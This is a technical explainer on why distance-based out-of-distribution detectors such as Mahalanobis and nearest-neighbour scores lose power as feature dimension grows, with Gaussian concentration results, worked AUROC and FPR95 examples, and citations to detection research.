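# The curse of dimensionality in out-of-distribution detection

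## How distance-based detectors decide that an input is foreign

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID), and all others are called out-of-distribution, or outliers. Many detectors use distance to decide. They take the list of numbers that a neural network computes from the input, measure how far it is from the lists computed from the training data, and flag the input if the distance is too large.

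Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" in the 1950s while working on a method for solving optimisation problems in stages. It now covers many difficulties that appear as data gain dimensions. The claim at issue in OOD detection is that more dimensions make outliers harder to detect because they come to look in-distribution. Morteza and Li (2021) make this claim for a Gaussian model in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*.

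### Why a classifier needs a detector

A classifier can only output one of its training classes. Its usual last step, the softmax, turns the network's raw class scores (the logits) into probabilities that add up to 1 over those classes, even when the input belongs to none of them. The softmax sometimes assigns nearly all of the probability for such an input to one class.

This happens in cancer diagnosis. Some hospitals identify tumours by DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on DNA that differs between tumour types, and use a neural network to match the pattern to a type. Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, collected 33 clinical samples of tumours that lay outside the training data. For 14 of them, the classifier's confidence was above 0.9, the clinical threshold, so a pathologist who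 looked only at the confidence would have had no warning. The team picked the 33 samples because the classifier had already failed on them, so this proportion does not estimate the error rate in ordinary practice.

Adding the missing classes to the training data helps only until another unfamiliar kind of input appears. *End-to-End Segmentation and Classification of Zooplankton Using Shadowgraphy and Convolutional Neural Networks* describes an underwater imaging system whose network had to assign camera faults and drifting debris to one of its known classes, at times with extreme confidence. The team added some debris classes but expected the same errors to return with the next unfamiliar species or unusual piece of detritus.

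Some outliers are harder to detect than others. A limb X-ray uploaded by mistake to a chest X-ray classifier, an example from *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness*, plainly does not belong. Researchers call such inputs far-OOD, and outliers that resemble the training classes near-OOD. *DisCoPatch* (2025) defines near-OOD as a slight change of meaning and far-OOD as a change of both meaning and domain.

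In practice, the distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD depends on how test sets are grouped. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, as training data and counts the similar collections CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD. The distinction is less clear when the training data is ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The benchmark counts iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, as far-OOD, while the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists it as near-OOD. Detectors often do much worse on near-OOD sets, so an average over them is hard to interpret without knowing which sets it includes.

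### From input to decision

In the tumour case, the input $x$ is a list of methylation measurements at 50,000 sites on a patient's DNA. Alom and colleagues trained a network to tell apart 65 classes of soft-tissue and bone tumour from such lists, and one of its late layers produces 500 numbers. These numbers form the feature vector $\phi(x)$, and their count is the feature dimension $d$. In image classifiers, the feature vector usually comes from the last layer before the class outputs. The detector then reduces $\phi(x)$ to a single score, which grows as the feature vector moves away from those of the training data, and flags the input as foreign if the score exceeds a threshold.

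Setting the threshold requires only ID data. One computes the scores of a batch of ID inputs and picks the value that 95% of them do not exceed, which for 1,000 inputs is the 950th smallest score. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) states the same rule in general form, setting the threshold at the $n(1-\alpha)$-th smallest distance among $n$ ID inputs, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated share of false alarms. Needing no outliers is convenient because nobody can list in advance every kind of foreign input that will turn up. However, the detector flags about 5% of ordinary inputs, and the share of outliers it misses is unknown until someone tests it.

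### FPR95 and AUROC

Two figures summarise such a test. FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier scores as more foreign than a randomly chosen ID input. An AUROC of 100% means perfect separation, and 50% is chance.

Suppose twenty ID inputs score the whole numbers from 1 to 20, one each, and five outliers score 8.5, 15.5, 22, 30 and 41. Accepting 95% of the ID inputs means accepting nineteen, so the detector flags any score above 19. Two of the five outliers score below 19, so FPR95 is 40%. Pairing every outlier with every ID input gives 100 pairs, and AUROC is the share in which the outlier scores higher. The outlier at 8.5 scores higher than eight ID inputs, the one at 15.5 higher than fifteen, and the other three higher than all twenty. That makes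 83 of the 100 pairs, so AUROC is 83%.

AUROC can be high even when FPR95 is poor. If all five outliers are moved to 18.5, each outscores eighteen of the twenty ID inputs, so AUROC rises to 90%. But all five are now below the threshold, so FPR95 is 100%. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a user has to pick one.

Most papers, including *OpenOOD* (2022), treat ID as the positive class, so a "false positive" in FPR95 is an outlier that the detector accepts as ID. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, treats OOD as positive but still sets its threshold on 95% of the ID data. Some papers report the share of outliers caught, which is 100% minus FPR95, and many flip the sign of the score so that higher means more familiar. Below, a higher score always means more foreign.

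A detector can also fail because the network's features don't separate foreign inputs from familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Nothing in that training rewards features that separate dogs from cats, and the feature vectors for dogs and cats overlapped heavily. A standard distance score reached an AUROC of 53.7%. They conclude that being far from the training features is different from coming from another distribution, and that detectors of this type test only for the first. This objection applies in any number of dimensions, so a poor score on real images is not by itself evidence of the curse of dimensionality.

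### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Mahalanobis detector for deep networks. It rests on a Gaussian model of the features. Each of the $C$ classes has its own mean $\mu_c$, and all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a $d \times d$ table of how much the features vary and how they vary together:

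$$\phi(x) \mid \text{class } c \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}(\mu_c, \Sigma)$$

The classes are then clouds of identical size, shape and orientation, centred in different places. Fitting them takes one pass over the $n$ training inputs. The mean of a class is the average of the feature vectors of its $n_c$ members, and the covariance comes from the deviation $\delta_i$ of each training vector from the mean of its own class $y_i$:

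$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\phi(x_i), \qquad \delta_i = \phi(x_i)-\hat\mu_{y_i}, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\,\delta_i^\top$$

The score of a new input is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_{c}\;(\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c)^\top\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance in the Mahalanobis distance rescales each direction by the spread of the data along it. For example, suppose that two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A vector that lies 10 units from the mean along the first feature has a squared Mahalanobis distance of $(10/10)^2 = 1$, while a vector that lies 10 units away along the second has a squared distance of $(10/1)^2 = 100$. The Euclidean distance is 10 in both cases.

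Under the model, the log of a class's density at a point equals a constant minus half the squared distance, so an input with a high score has low density under every class. The density of the training data as a whole, however, sums the contributions of all classes, not just the nearest. Morteza and Li built a score from that sum and compared it with the nearest-mean version on CIFAR-100. The average FPR95 was 57.03% for the sum and 57.01% for the nearest mean, so using only the nearest class did not worsen detection there.

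Real features may not be Gaussian. Lee and colleagues justified the assumption by noting that a classifier built on Gaussian classes with a shared covariance gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. This makes the Gaussian model compatible with a softmax network, but many non-Gaussian features are compatible with one too.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that some ImageNet classifiers badly violate the assumptions. In SwinV2-B, the feature vectors varied in length far more than high-dimensional Gaussian samples, which all have nearly the same length, and the spread of the features differed from class to class. A vision transformer with a different training recipe fit the assumptions well. On NINCO, a near-OOD test set, the vision transformer had an FPR95 of 31.3% and SwinV2-B had 58.2%, although SwinV2-B was the more accurate classifier.

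The high scores in the 2018 paper come partly from two additions to the distance formula. Lee and colleagues changed each input slightly before scoring it and combined scores from several layers. With CIFAR-10 as training data and photographs of house numbers as outliers, the plain distance had an FPR95 of about 45%, and the two additions lowered it to under 4%. Müller and Hein note that researchers have since moved to the features just before the logits.

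### The nearest-neighbour score

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the Gaussian model and kept the training vectors themselves. Their detector first scales every feature vector to length 1, $z = \phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$. For a new input it computes the Euclidean distance from $z$ to each scaled training vector, sorts these distances, and takes the $k$-th smallest as the score:

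$$s_{k\text{-NN}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest training vector. With $k = 1$, the detector would accept an outlier that happened to lie close to a single stray training example; a larger $k$ requires more training examples nearby. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and $k = 1{,}000$ for the 1.2 million of ImageNet. Performance depends roughly on the ratio of $k$ to $n$. When they kept a random 1% of the ImageNet vectors and cut $k$ to 10, the average FPR95 rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%.

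Without the scaling step, FPR95 on ImageNet was 61 percentage points worse. In the network tested, the ID feature vectors were longer than those of the outliers, and long vectors can lie far apart even when they point in similar directions. Unscaled distances therefore made familiar inputs look foreign.

Sun and colleagues present the nearest-neighbour score as better than the Mahalanobis score, and on average it was. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, its FPR95 averaged 29.2% over five outlier sets, against 37.9% for the Mahalanobis score. But the Mahalanobis score did better on three of the five sets, and its average was worse because it did very poorly on the other two.

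### How wide feature vectors are

In the 2022 experiments, ResNet-18 produced 512 features on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 produced 2,048 on ImageNet. Current vision models have a wider range of feature counts. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a family of general-purpose image networks with 21 million to 6.7 billion parameters, in which larger networks produce more features. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) used 768 features from a mid-sized DINOv3 model and 384 from a small model of the previous generation, DINOv2. The large DINOv3 model in *RootQuantV2* (2026) produces 1,024. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) lists 1,536 for the biggest DINOv2 model and 4,096 for the biggest DINOv3 model.

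Users can also concatenate several outputs of one network into a single vector. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) does this with DINOv3 to get a vector of 6,144 numbers, then projects it down to 512.

Alom and colleagues tested two distance-based scores in the same 500 dimensions, with bone and soft-tissue tumours as training classes and brain tumours as outliers. The Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 47.3%, while the nearest-neighbour score, which averages the distances to the five closest training vectors, had an FPR95 of 7.8%. The Mahalanobis score more likely did badly because it requires a 500-by-500 covariance matrix, which the team had to estimate from 832 training samples. The nearest-neighbour score doesn't use this matrix. Alom and colleagues instead attributed the weak result to the known trouble with distances in high-dimensional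 spaces, as practitioners readily do when a detector does badly, but that explanation doesn't account for the nearest-neighbour score's much better result in the same space.

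## Where Gaussian samples lie as dimension grows

Under the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score, the distance from an ID input to its own class mean follows a known law. Subtracting the mean $\mu$ from the feature vector and rescaling by the covariance gives

$$x = \Sigma^{-1/2}(\phi - \mu) \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}(0, I_d)$$

This is the standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, which has $d$ independent coordinates, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then the squared length, or squared norm, of $x$. The typical distance of familiar inputs from their mean and the spread of those distances therefore depend only on $d$.

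### The length of a sample

The squared norm is a sum of $d$ squared normal variables:

$$\lVert x\rVert^2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_d^2$$

The squared norm of a standard Gaussian sample in $d$ dimensions is the sum of the squares of its coordinates $x_i$, so it has a chi-square distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. Each $x_i$ has mean 0 and variance 1, so $x_i^2$ has mean 1. The fourth power of a standard normal variable has mean 3, so the variance of $x_i^2$ is $3 - 1^2 = 2$. The coordinates are independent, so the variances add, and the squared norm has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. In 1,000 dimensions, the mean is 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 45.

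The spread of the squared norm grows with $d$, but the spread of the norm itself hardly changes. To see how both can be true, write the norm as $\sqrt d + e$, where $e$ is its deviation from $\sqrt d$, and square it:

$$(\sqrt d + e)^2 = d + 2\sqrt d\,e + e^2$$

When $d$ is large and $e$ is around 1, the last term is negligible. The squared norm then misses $d$ by about $2\sqrt d\,e$. This miss has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$, so $e$ has a standard deviation of

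$$\frac{\sqrt{2d}}{2\sqrt d} = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} \approx 0.71$$

and $d$ cancels. Squaring multiplies a small deviation by $2\sqrt d$, which is where all the growth comes from. In 1,000 dimensions, the square roots of $1{,}000 - 45$ and $1{,}000 + 45$ are 30.9 and 32.3, each about 0.7 away from $\sqrt{1{,}000} = 31.6$.

The same expansion shows that the average norm is slightly below $\sqrt d$. The squared norm averages exactly $d$, which means $2\sqrt d\,e + e^2$ must average zero, so $e$ averages about $-1/(4\sqrt d)$. The table gives exact values, up to the 4,096 features of the biggest DINOv3 model.

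| Dimension $d$ | $\sqrt d$ | Mean norm | Standard deviation of norm | Relative spread of norm | Standard deviation of squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 76% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 3.08 | 0.70 | 23% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 9.98 | 0.71 | 7.1% | 14.1 |
| 1,000 | 31.62 | 31.61 | 0.71 | 2.2% | 44.7 |
| 4,096 | 64.00 | 64.00 | 0.71 | 1.1% | 90.5 |

Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, checked this by simulating 100 random points in each of seven dimensions from one to a million. In a million dimensions, the average norm was 1,000.03. From ten dimensions upwards, the variance of the norm stayed between 0.36 and 0.54, close to the theoretical 0.5.

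In high dimensions, Gaussian samples all have nearly the same length, an effect called norm concentration. The variation is small only relative to the length itself. In absolute terms, lengths vary as much in 4,096 dimensions as in 100.

### The Gaussian annulus theorem

A standard deviation does not tell us how rare large deviations are. The Gaussian annulus theorem does. An annulus is the region between two spheres with the same centre, and the theorem puts almost all samples in one of fixed thickness around radius $\sqrt d$. In the version that Wegner proves, for every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and $\sqrt d$,

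$$P\big(\,\big|\lVert x\rVert - \sqrt d\,\big| \ge \varepsilon\,\big) \;\le\; 2\,e^{-\varepsilon^2/16}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $d$. With $\varepsilon = 10$ it is about 0.004, so in any dimension from 100 upwards, at least 99.6% of samples have a norm within 10 of $\sqrt d$. In 100 dimensions this range is 0 to 20, which hardly restricts the norm, but in 4,096 dimensions it is only 54 to 74.

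The proof has two steps. The first factors the deviation of the squared norm:

$$\big|\lVert x\rVert^2 - d\,\big| = \big|\lVert x\rVert - \sqrt d\,\big|\cdot\big(\lVert x\rVert + \sqrt d\,\big)$$

The second factor is at least $\sqrt d$, so if the norm is off by $\varepsilon$, the squared norm is off by at least $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. The second step applies Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of independent mean-zero terms is far from zero. A deviation of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ is the same number of standard deviations of the squared norm in every dimension, so the bound again does not depend on $d$.

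The constant 16 is very conservative. The bound is uninformative until $\varepsilon$ exceeds 3.3, where it first falls below 1. That is 4.7 standard deviations of the norm, and in high dimensions only a few samples in a million deviate that far. The theorem is useful because it gives a single guarantee that holds in every dimension. The chi-square distribution is better for setting actual thresholds.

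### Why samples avoid the densest point

The density of the standard Gaussian is highest at the origin and falls steadily outwards:

$$p(x) = (2\pi)^{-d/2}\, e^{-\lVert x\rVert^2/2}$$

In 100 dimensions, the density of a standard Gaussian at the origin is $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$, times the density at a distance of 10, where the samples are. Samples still almost never fall near the origin, because the probability of landing in a region is its density multiplied by its volume, and there is almost no volume near the origin.

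A thin shell at radius $r$ has a volume proportional to $r^{d-1}$, so the norm has a density proportional to

$$r^{d-1}\,e^{-r^2/2}$$

Three equally thin shells at radii 5, 10 and 20 show where samples from a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions lie. From radius 5 to 10, the shell's volume grows by a factor of $2^{99}$, about $6\times10^{29}$, while the density falls by a factor of only $2\times10^{16}$, so the shell at 10 holds about $3\times10^{13}$ times as much probability as the shell at 5. From 10 to 20, the volume grows by the same factor, but the density falls by a factor of about $10^{65}$, so the shell at 20 holds practically none of the probability.

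The two effects balance at $r = \sqrt{d-1}$, where the logarithm of the expression above, $(d-1)\log r - r^2/2$, has its maximum. Its second derivative there is $-2$ in every dimension. A normal density whose logarithm has this second derivative has a variance of 1/2, which is a second way to derive the standard deviation of 0.71.

Vershynin's *High-Dimensional Probability* shows that a standard Gaussian sample in $d$ dimensions lands within $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ of any fixed point with probability at most $(\sqrt e\,\varepsilon)^d$. Samples usually lie about $\sqrt d$ from the origin. Setting $\varepsilon = 1/2$, the probability that a sample lies within half that distance is at most about four in a billion in 100 dimensions and about $10^{-84}$ in 1,000.

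Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with images in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They centre a Gaussian on a plain grey picture, so that picture has the highest density of any image. None of the samples they draw looks plain grey, because each pixel deviates randomly and all the deviations would have to be small at once.

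### Angles and distances between samples

Two independent samples $x$ and $y$ are nearly at right angles. Their inner product $x_1y_1 + \dots + x_dy_d$ is a sum of $d$ independent terms, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so it has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt d$. To get the cosine of the angle between them, one divides by the two norms, which are about $\sqrt d$ each:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert} \approx \frac{x\cdot y}{d}$$

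The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of $\sqrt d/d = 1/\sqrt d$. In 100 dimensions this is 0.1, or an angle of about 90° give or take 6°. In 4,096 dimensions it is 0.016, or about 90° give or take 0.9°. The raw inner product instead spreads out as $d$ grows. In Wegner's simulations, its variance rose from about 10 in ten dimensions to about 101,000 in 100,000 dimensions.

If $u$ is a vector of length 1 fixed in advance, the component of a standard Gaussian sample along $u$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, whatever $d$ is. A sample in 4,096 dimensions has a norm of about 64, but its component along $u$ typically has a magnitude of only about 1, because the norm combines thousands of small components.

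The distance between two samples $x$ and $y$ can be derived from the norm of a single sample. Each coordinate of $x - y$ is normal with variance 2, so $x - y$ is a standard Gaussian vector scaled by $\sqrt 2$. Its norm is therefore about $\sqrt{2d}$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2 \times 0.71 \approx 1$. The Pythagorean theorem gives the same typical distance if $x$ and $y$ are treated as perpendicular sides of length $\sqrt d$. In Wegner's simulations, the average distance in 100,000 dimensions was 447.35, against a prediction of 447.21, and the variance of the distance stayed between 0.89 and 1.10 from ten dimensions upwards.

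Nearly every sample lies closer to the centre than to another sample chosen at random. In 1,000 dimensions, the distance is about 31.6 to the centre and 44.7 to the other sample. The centre is the point with the smallest average squared distance to the samples, although no sample lies near it.

### The typical set

Information theory has a name for the region where the samples are. The information content of a point is $-\log p(x)$, and its average over the distribution is the entropy $H$. The typical set consists of the points whose information content is close to that average. The textbook definition applies to a long sequence of independent draws and averages over the sequence. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that the $d$ independent coordinates of one vector can play the part of the sequence, which gives the condition

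$$\frac{1}{d}\,\big|-\log p(x) - H\,\big| \le \epsilon$$

for a small tolerance $\epsilon$. For the standard Gaussian, $-\log p(x)$ is a constant plus $\lVert x\rVert^2/2$, and $H$ is the same constant plus $d/2$. The condition becomes

$$\frac12\left|\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{d} - 1\right| \le \epsilon$$

which describes an annulus around radius $\sqrt d$. The quantity $\lVert x\rVert^2/d$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/d}$, which shrinks as $d$ grows, so any fixed tolerance eventually takes in almost every sample. In 1,000 dimensions, $\epsilon = 0.045$ covers norms from 30.2 to 33.0 and about 95% of samples. At the origin the left-hand side is exactly 1/2, so for any smaller tolerance the densest point lies outside the typical set. This observation is the basis of typicality tests, which flag an input whose density is unusually high as well as one whose density is unusually low.

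Membership in the typical set depends only on the norm here, so the set also contains points that no one would ever draw from the Gaussian. The vector $(\sqrt d, 0, \dots, 0)$ has the right norm, but in 1,000 dimensions it requires one normal variable to be 31.6 and all the others to be 0. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) construct a distribution of such points. They draw two coordinates from a circle of radius $\sqrt 2$ and repeat the pair until the vector is full. Every vector built this way has norm $\sqrt d$, so a check on the norm accepts all of them.

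Li (2021), in *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models*, shows that the difference matters in practice. Glow, an image generator that turns Gaussian vectors into pictures, produced unrealistic pictures when Li gave it vectors that had a suitable norm but whose entries were skewed, heavy-tailed or dependent on one another. Li therefore treats lying in the annulus as necessary but not sufficient for typicality. This use of the term is stricter than the entropy definition above.

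### Which assumptions the results need

The average squared norm equals $d$ whenever each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, even if the coordinates are dependent. If the coordinates are also uncorrelated, the inner product of two independent samples still has a standard deviation of $\sqrt d$, and their squared distance still averages $2d$.

The narrow spread of the norm needs more. With independent coordinates whose fourth power averages $\kappa$, the squared norm has variance $d(\kappa - 1)$, and the expansion used earlier gives the norm a standard deviation of about

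$$\tfrac12\sqrt{\kappa - 1}$$

Normal coordinates have $\kappa = 3$, which gives a spread of 0.71 again. Coordinates distributed uniformly over an interval have $\kappa = 1.8$, which gives 0.45. If each coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, $\kappa = 1$ and every vector has norm exactly $\sqrt d$. Norms therefore concentrate for other distributions too, but the figure 0.71 and the chi-square law are specific to the Gaussian. A finite fourth moment is enough to keep the spread bounded. To get a tail bound like that of the annulus theorem, Vershynin assumes that the coordinates' tails are no heavier than a normal variable's, up to a constant factor.

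Independent coordinates are sufficient but not necessary for the norm to have a bounded spread as dimension grows. Geometers long conjectured that the spread is also bounded for every log-concave distribution with uncorrelated coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. *Digesting the proof of the sharp thin-shell inequality* (2026) gives Gaussians and uniform distributions on bounded convex sets as examples. Klartag and Lehec proved the conjecture in *Thin-shell bounds via parallel coupling* (2025). The best earlier bound grew as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dimension, according to the survey *The Localization Method for High-Dimensional Inequalities* (2025).

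Concentration fails when all coordinates share a random scale. For example, multiplying a standard Gaussian vector $z$ by either $\sqrt{0.5}$ or $\sqrt{1.5}$, chosen by a coin toss, gives coordinates that are uncorrelated and each have mean 0 and variance 1. But in 1,000 dimensions, the norm is close to either 22.4 or 38.7 and almost never close to 31.6. Its standard deviation grows from 8.2 in 1,000 dimensions to 16.6 in 4,096, staying at about 27% of the mean norm. Distances between samples also cluster, near 31.6, 44.7 and 54.8 in 1,000 dimensions. Angles do not change, because rescaling a vector does not change its direction.

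The multivariate Student's t distribution, a standard model for heavy-tailed data, works the same way but with a continuous range of scales. A shared scale also plausibly describes the uneven feature lengths that Müller and Hein found in SwinV2-B.

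## Why a fixed separation is harder to detect in more dimensions

On average, an outlier displaced from the ID mean by a fixed length has a larger squared distance from that mean than an ID input does, and the difference is the same for any number of dimensions. But the random variation in squared distance grows with the number of dimensions and eventually hides the difference.

### The gap and the noise

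Suppose ID vectors follow $\mathcal{N}(0, I_d)$, the distribution of one class after rescaling, and outliers follow $\mathcal{N}(\mu, I_d)$, which has the same spread but a different mean. The separation $r$ is the length of $\mu$. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so $r = 5$ puts the outliers' mean five standard deviations from the ID mean. The score is the squared distance to the ID mean, $\lVert x\rVert^2$.

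An outlier is the sum of the shift $\mu$ and a standard Gaussian vector $z$, so its score has three parts:

$$\lVert \mu + z\rVert^2 = \lVert z\rVert^2 + 2\,\mu\cdot z + r^2$$

The first part has the same distribution as an ID score, with mean $d$ and variance $2d$. The second part is normal with mean 0 and variance $4r^2$, because $\mu\cdot z$ is $r$ times the component of $z$ along the shift, which has variance 1. These two parts are uncorrelated because replacing $z$ with $-z$ reverses the sign of the second and leaves the first unchanged, so their variances add. The third part is constant and adds no variance.

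| | Mean score | Variance of score |
|---|---|---|
| ID | $d$ | $2d$ |
| OOD | $d + r^2$ | $2d + 4r^2$ |

The gap between the means is $r^2$ for any number of dimensions $d$, while the standard deviation of the ID scores is $\sqrt{2d}$. With $r = 5$, the gap is 25, and the standard deviation is 4.5 in 10 dimensions and 90.5 in 4,096.

Rotating the coordinates so that the first axis points along $\mu$ shows where the extra noise comes from. Rotation preserves vector lengths and the standard Gaussian distribution, so only the first coordinate's distribution differs between the two groups. With $r = 5$, the square of that coordinate averages 1 for ID inputs and 26 for outliers. Each of the other $d - 1$ coordinates is standard Gaussian in both groups, so its square adds a variance of 2 to the score and nothing to the gap between the mean scores. If the direction of the shift were known, a detector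 could ignore those coordinates, but squared distance gives all coordinates equal weight. The rotation also shows that the score's performance depends on the length of the shift but not on its direction.

### Detection rates for a separation of five

The scores are sums of many independent terms, so in high dimensions both are approximately normal. AUROC is the probability that an outlier's score minus an ID input's score is positive. This difference has mean $r^2$ and variance $2d + (2d + 4r^2)$, which gives

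$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{r^2}{\sqrt{4d + 4r^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. For FPR95, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is about $d + 1.645\sqrt{2d}$, and the share of outliers below it is

$$\text{FPR95} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{2d} - r^2}{\sqrt{2d + 4r^2}}\right)$$

The table compares these approximations for $r = 5$ with values from the exact distributions of the scores. ID scores follow a chi-square distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, and outlier scores follow a noncentral chi-square distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom and noncentrality $r^2$.

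| Dimension $d$ | AUROC, approximate | AUROC, exact | FPR95, approximate | FPR95, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.3% | 99.1% | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 86.8% | 87.0% | 46.0% | 50.3% |
| 1,000 | 65.2% | 65.2% | 85.5% | 86.0% |
| 4,096 | 57.7% | 57.7% | 91.3% | 91.4% |

The approximation is roughest for FPR95 in 100 dimensions, where it is too low by about four percentage points. A chi-square distribution has a longer upper tail than a normal one, so the true threshold is 124.3 rather than the 123.3 that the normal approximation gives. The outliers' scores are also skewed, with a median of about 124.2 and a mean of 125. The threshold therefore falls where outlier scores are most common, and a small error in its position changes FPR95 noticeably. AUROC is less affected because most of the skew cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

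For large $d$, AUROC exceeds 50% by about $0.2\,r^2/\sqrt d$. Quadrupling the dimension therefore halves the detector's advantage over chance, as roughly happens between 1,000 and 4,096 dimensions. FPR95 rises towards 95%, the rate at which the detector accepts ID inputs. FPR95 deteriorates sooner than AUROC. In 100 dimensions, the detector misses half of the outliers even though its AUROC is 87%.

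Engineers use the same model to monitor equipment and signals. *Wavelet-Packet-based Noise Signatures With Higher-Order Statistics for Anomaly Prediction* (2025) sets its threshold from the chi-square distribution and describes the noncentrality as governing the separation between normal and anomalous data. This is correct for a fixed number of features, but the separation also depends on that number. With a noncentrality of 25, a detector that accepts 95% of normal data catches about 96% of anomalies in 10 dimensions and about 9% in 4,096.

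### The same result in lengths

Using distance instead of squared distance doesn't improve detection, even though the standard deviation of the distance stays at about 0.71 in high dimensions while that of the squared distance keeps growing. Squaring preserves the order of non-negative numbers, so the two scores rank all inputs identically and have the same AUROC and FPR95.

When the score is a length, the noise stays constant and the signal shrinks. The typical length of an outlier is about $\sqrt{d + r^2}$, and when $d$ is much larger than $r^2$,

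$$\sqrt{d + r^2} \approx \sqrt d + \frac{r^2}{2\sqrt d}$$

A shift of 5 lengthens a typical vector from 31.6 to 32.0 in 1,000 dimensions, and from 64.0 to 64.2 in 4,096. Both increases are smaller than the standard deviation of the length, which is about 0.71. Dividing the increase $r^2/(2\sqrt d)$ by the standard deviation $1/\sqrt 2$ gives $r^2/\sqrt{2d}$, the same signal-to-noise ratio as for squared distance.

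The increase is small because the shift is nearly perpendicular to the noise. The outlier moves five standard deviations, but hardly any of that movement is away from the centre. Similarly, someone who stands 64 metres from a post and walks 5 metres at right angles to its direction ends up 64.2 metres from the post.

### How fast the separation must grow

For detection to stay equally good as $d$ grows, $r^2$ must keep pace with $\sqrt d$, so $r$ must grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$. Under the normal approximation, an AUROC of 95% requires the following separations:

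| Dimension $d$ | Separation $r$ needed for an AUROC of 95% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 |
| 4,096 | 14.7 |

The required separation grows only as the fourth root of the dimension, so multiplying the dimension by 10,000 multiplies the separation by only about 10. But if the separation stays fixed, detection still falls to chance as the dimension grows.

Kock and Preinerstorfer (2017), in *Power in High-Dimensional Testing Problems*, prove the rule for a test that flags a vector when its squared norm exceeds a chi-square threshold. They fix the share of false alarms and ask when the share of shifted vectors caught tends to 100%. This happens if and only if

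$$\rho = \frac{r^2}{\sqrt d} \to \infty$$

Their proof subtracts $d$ from the score and divides by $\sqrt{2d}$. After this standardisation, ID scores tend to a standard normal distribution, so the threshold tends to a constant, which is 1.645 when the test accepts 95% of ID inputs. The shift adds a term with mean $\rho/\sqrt 2$ and variance $2\rho/\sqrt d$. If $\rho$ approaches a finite limit, this variance vanishes, and the scores of shifted vectors tend to a normal distribution with mean $\rho/\sqrt 2$ and variance 1. The test then misses a share

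$$\Phi\!\left(1.645 - \frac{\rho}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

of them, however large $d$ becomes. If $\rho$ grows without bound, the mean outruns both the threshold and the spread, and the test catches nearly everything. For a fixed separation, $\rho$ tends to zero and the missed share tends to 95%.

The test in this proof is designed for a batch of $n$ vectors with the same mean. It adds them and divides the sum by $\sqrt n$, which leaves the noise variance at 1 but multiplies the shift by $\sqrt n$. Batches can therefore make up for high dimension. With $r = 5$ and $d = 4{,}096$, the AUROC is 58% for a single input, but nine outliers with the same mean have a combined separation of 15, which raises the AUROC to about 96% against batches of nine ID inputs. This works only if the whole batch comes from the same foreign source, such as one faulty camera, because the shifts of unrelated outliers point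 in different directions and partly cancel.

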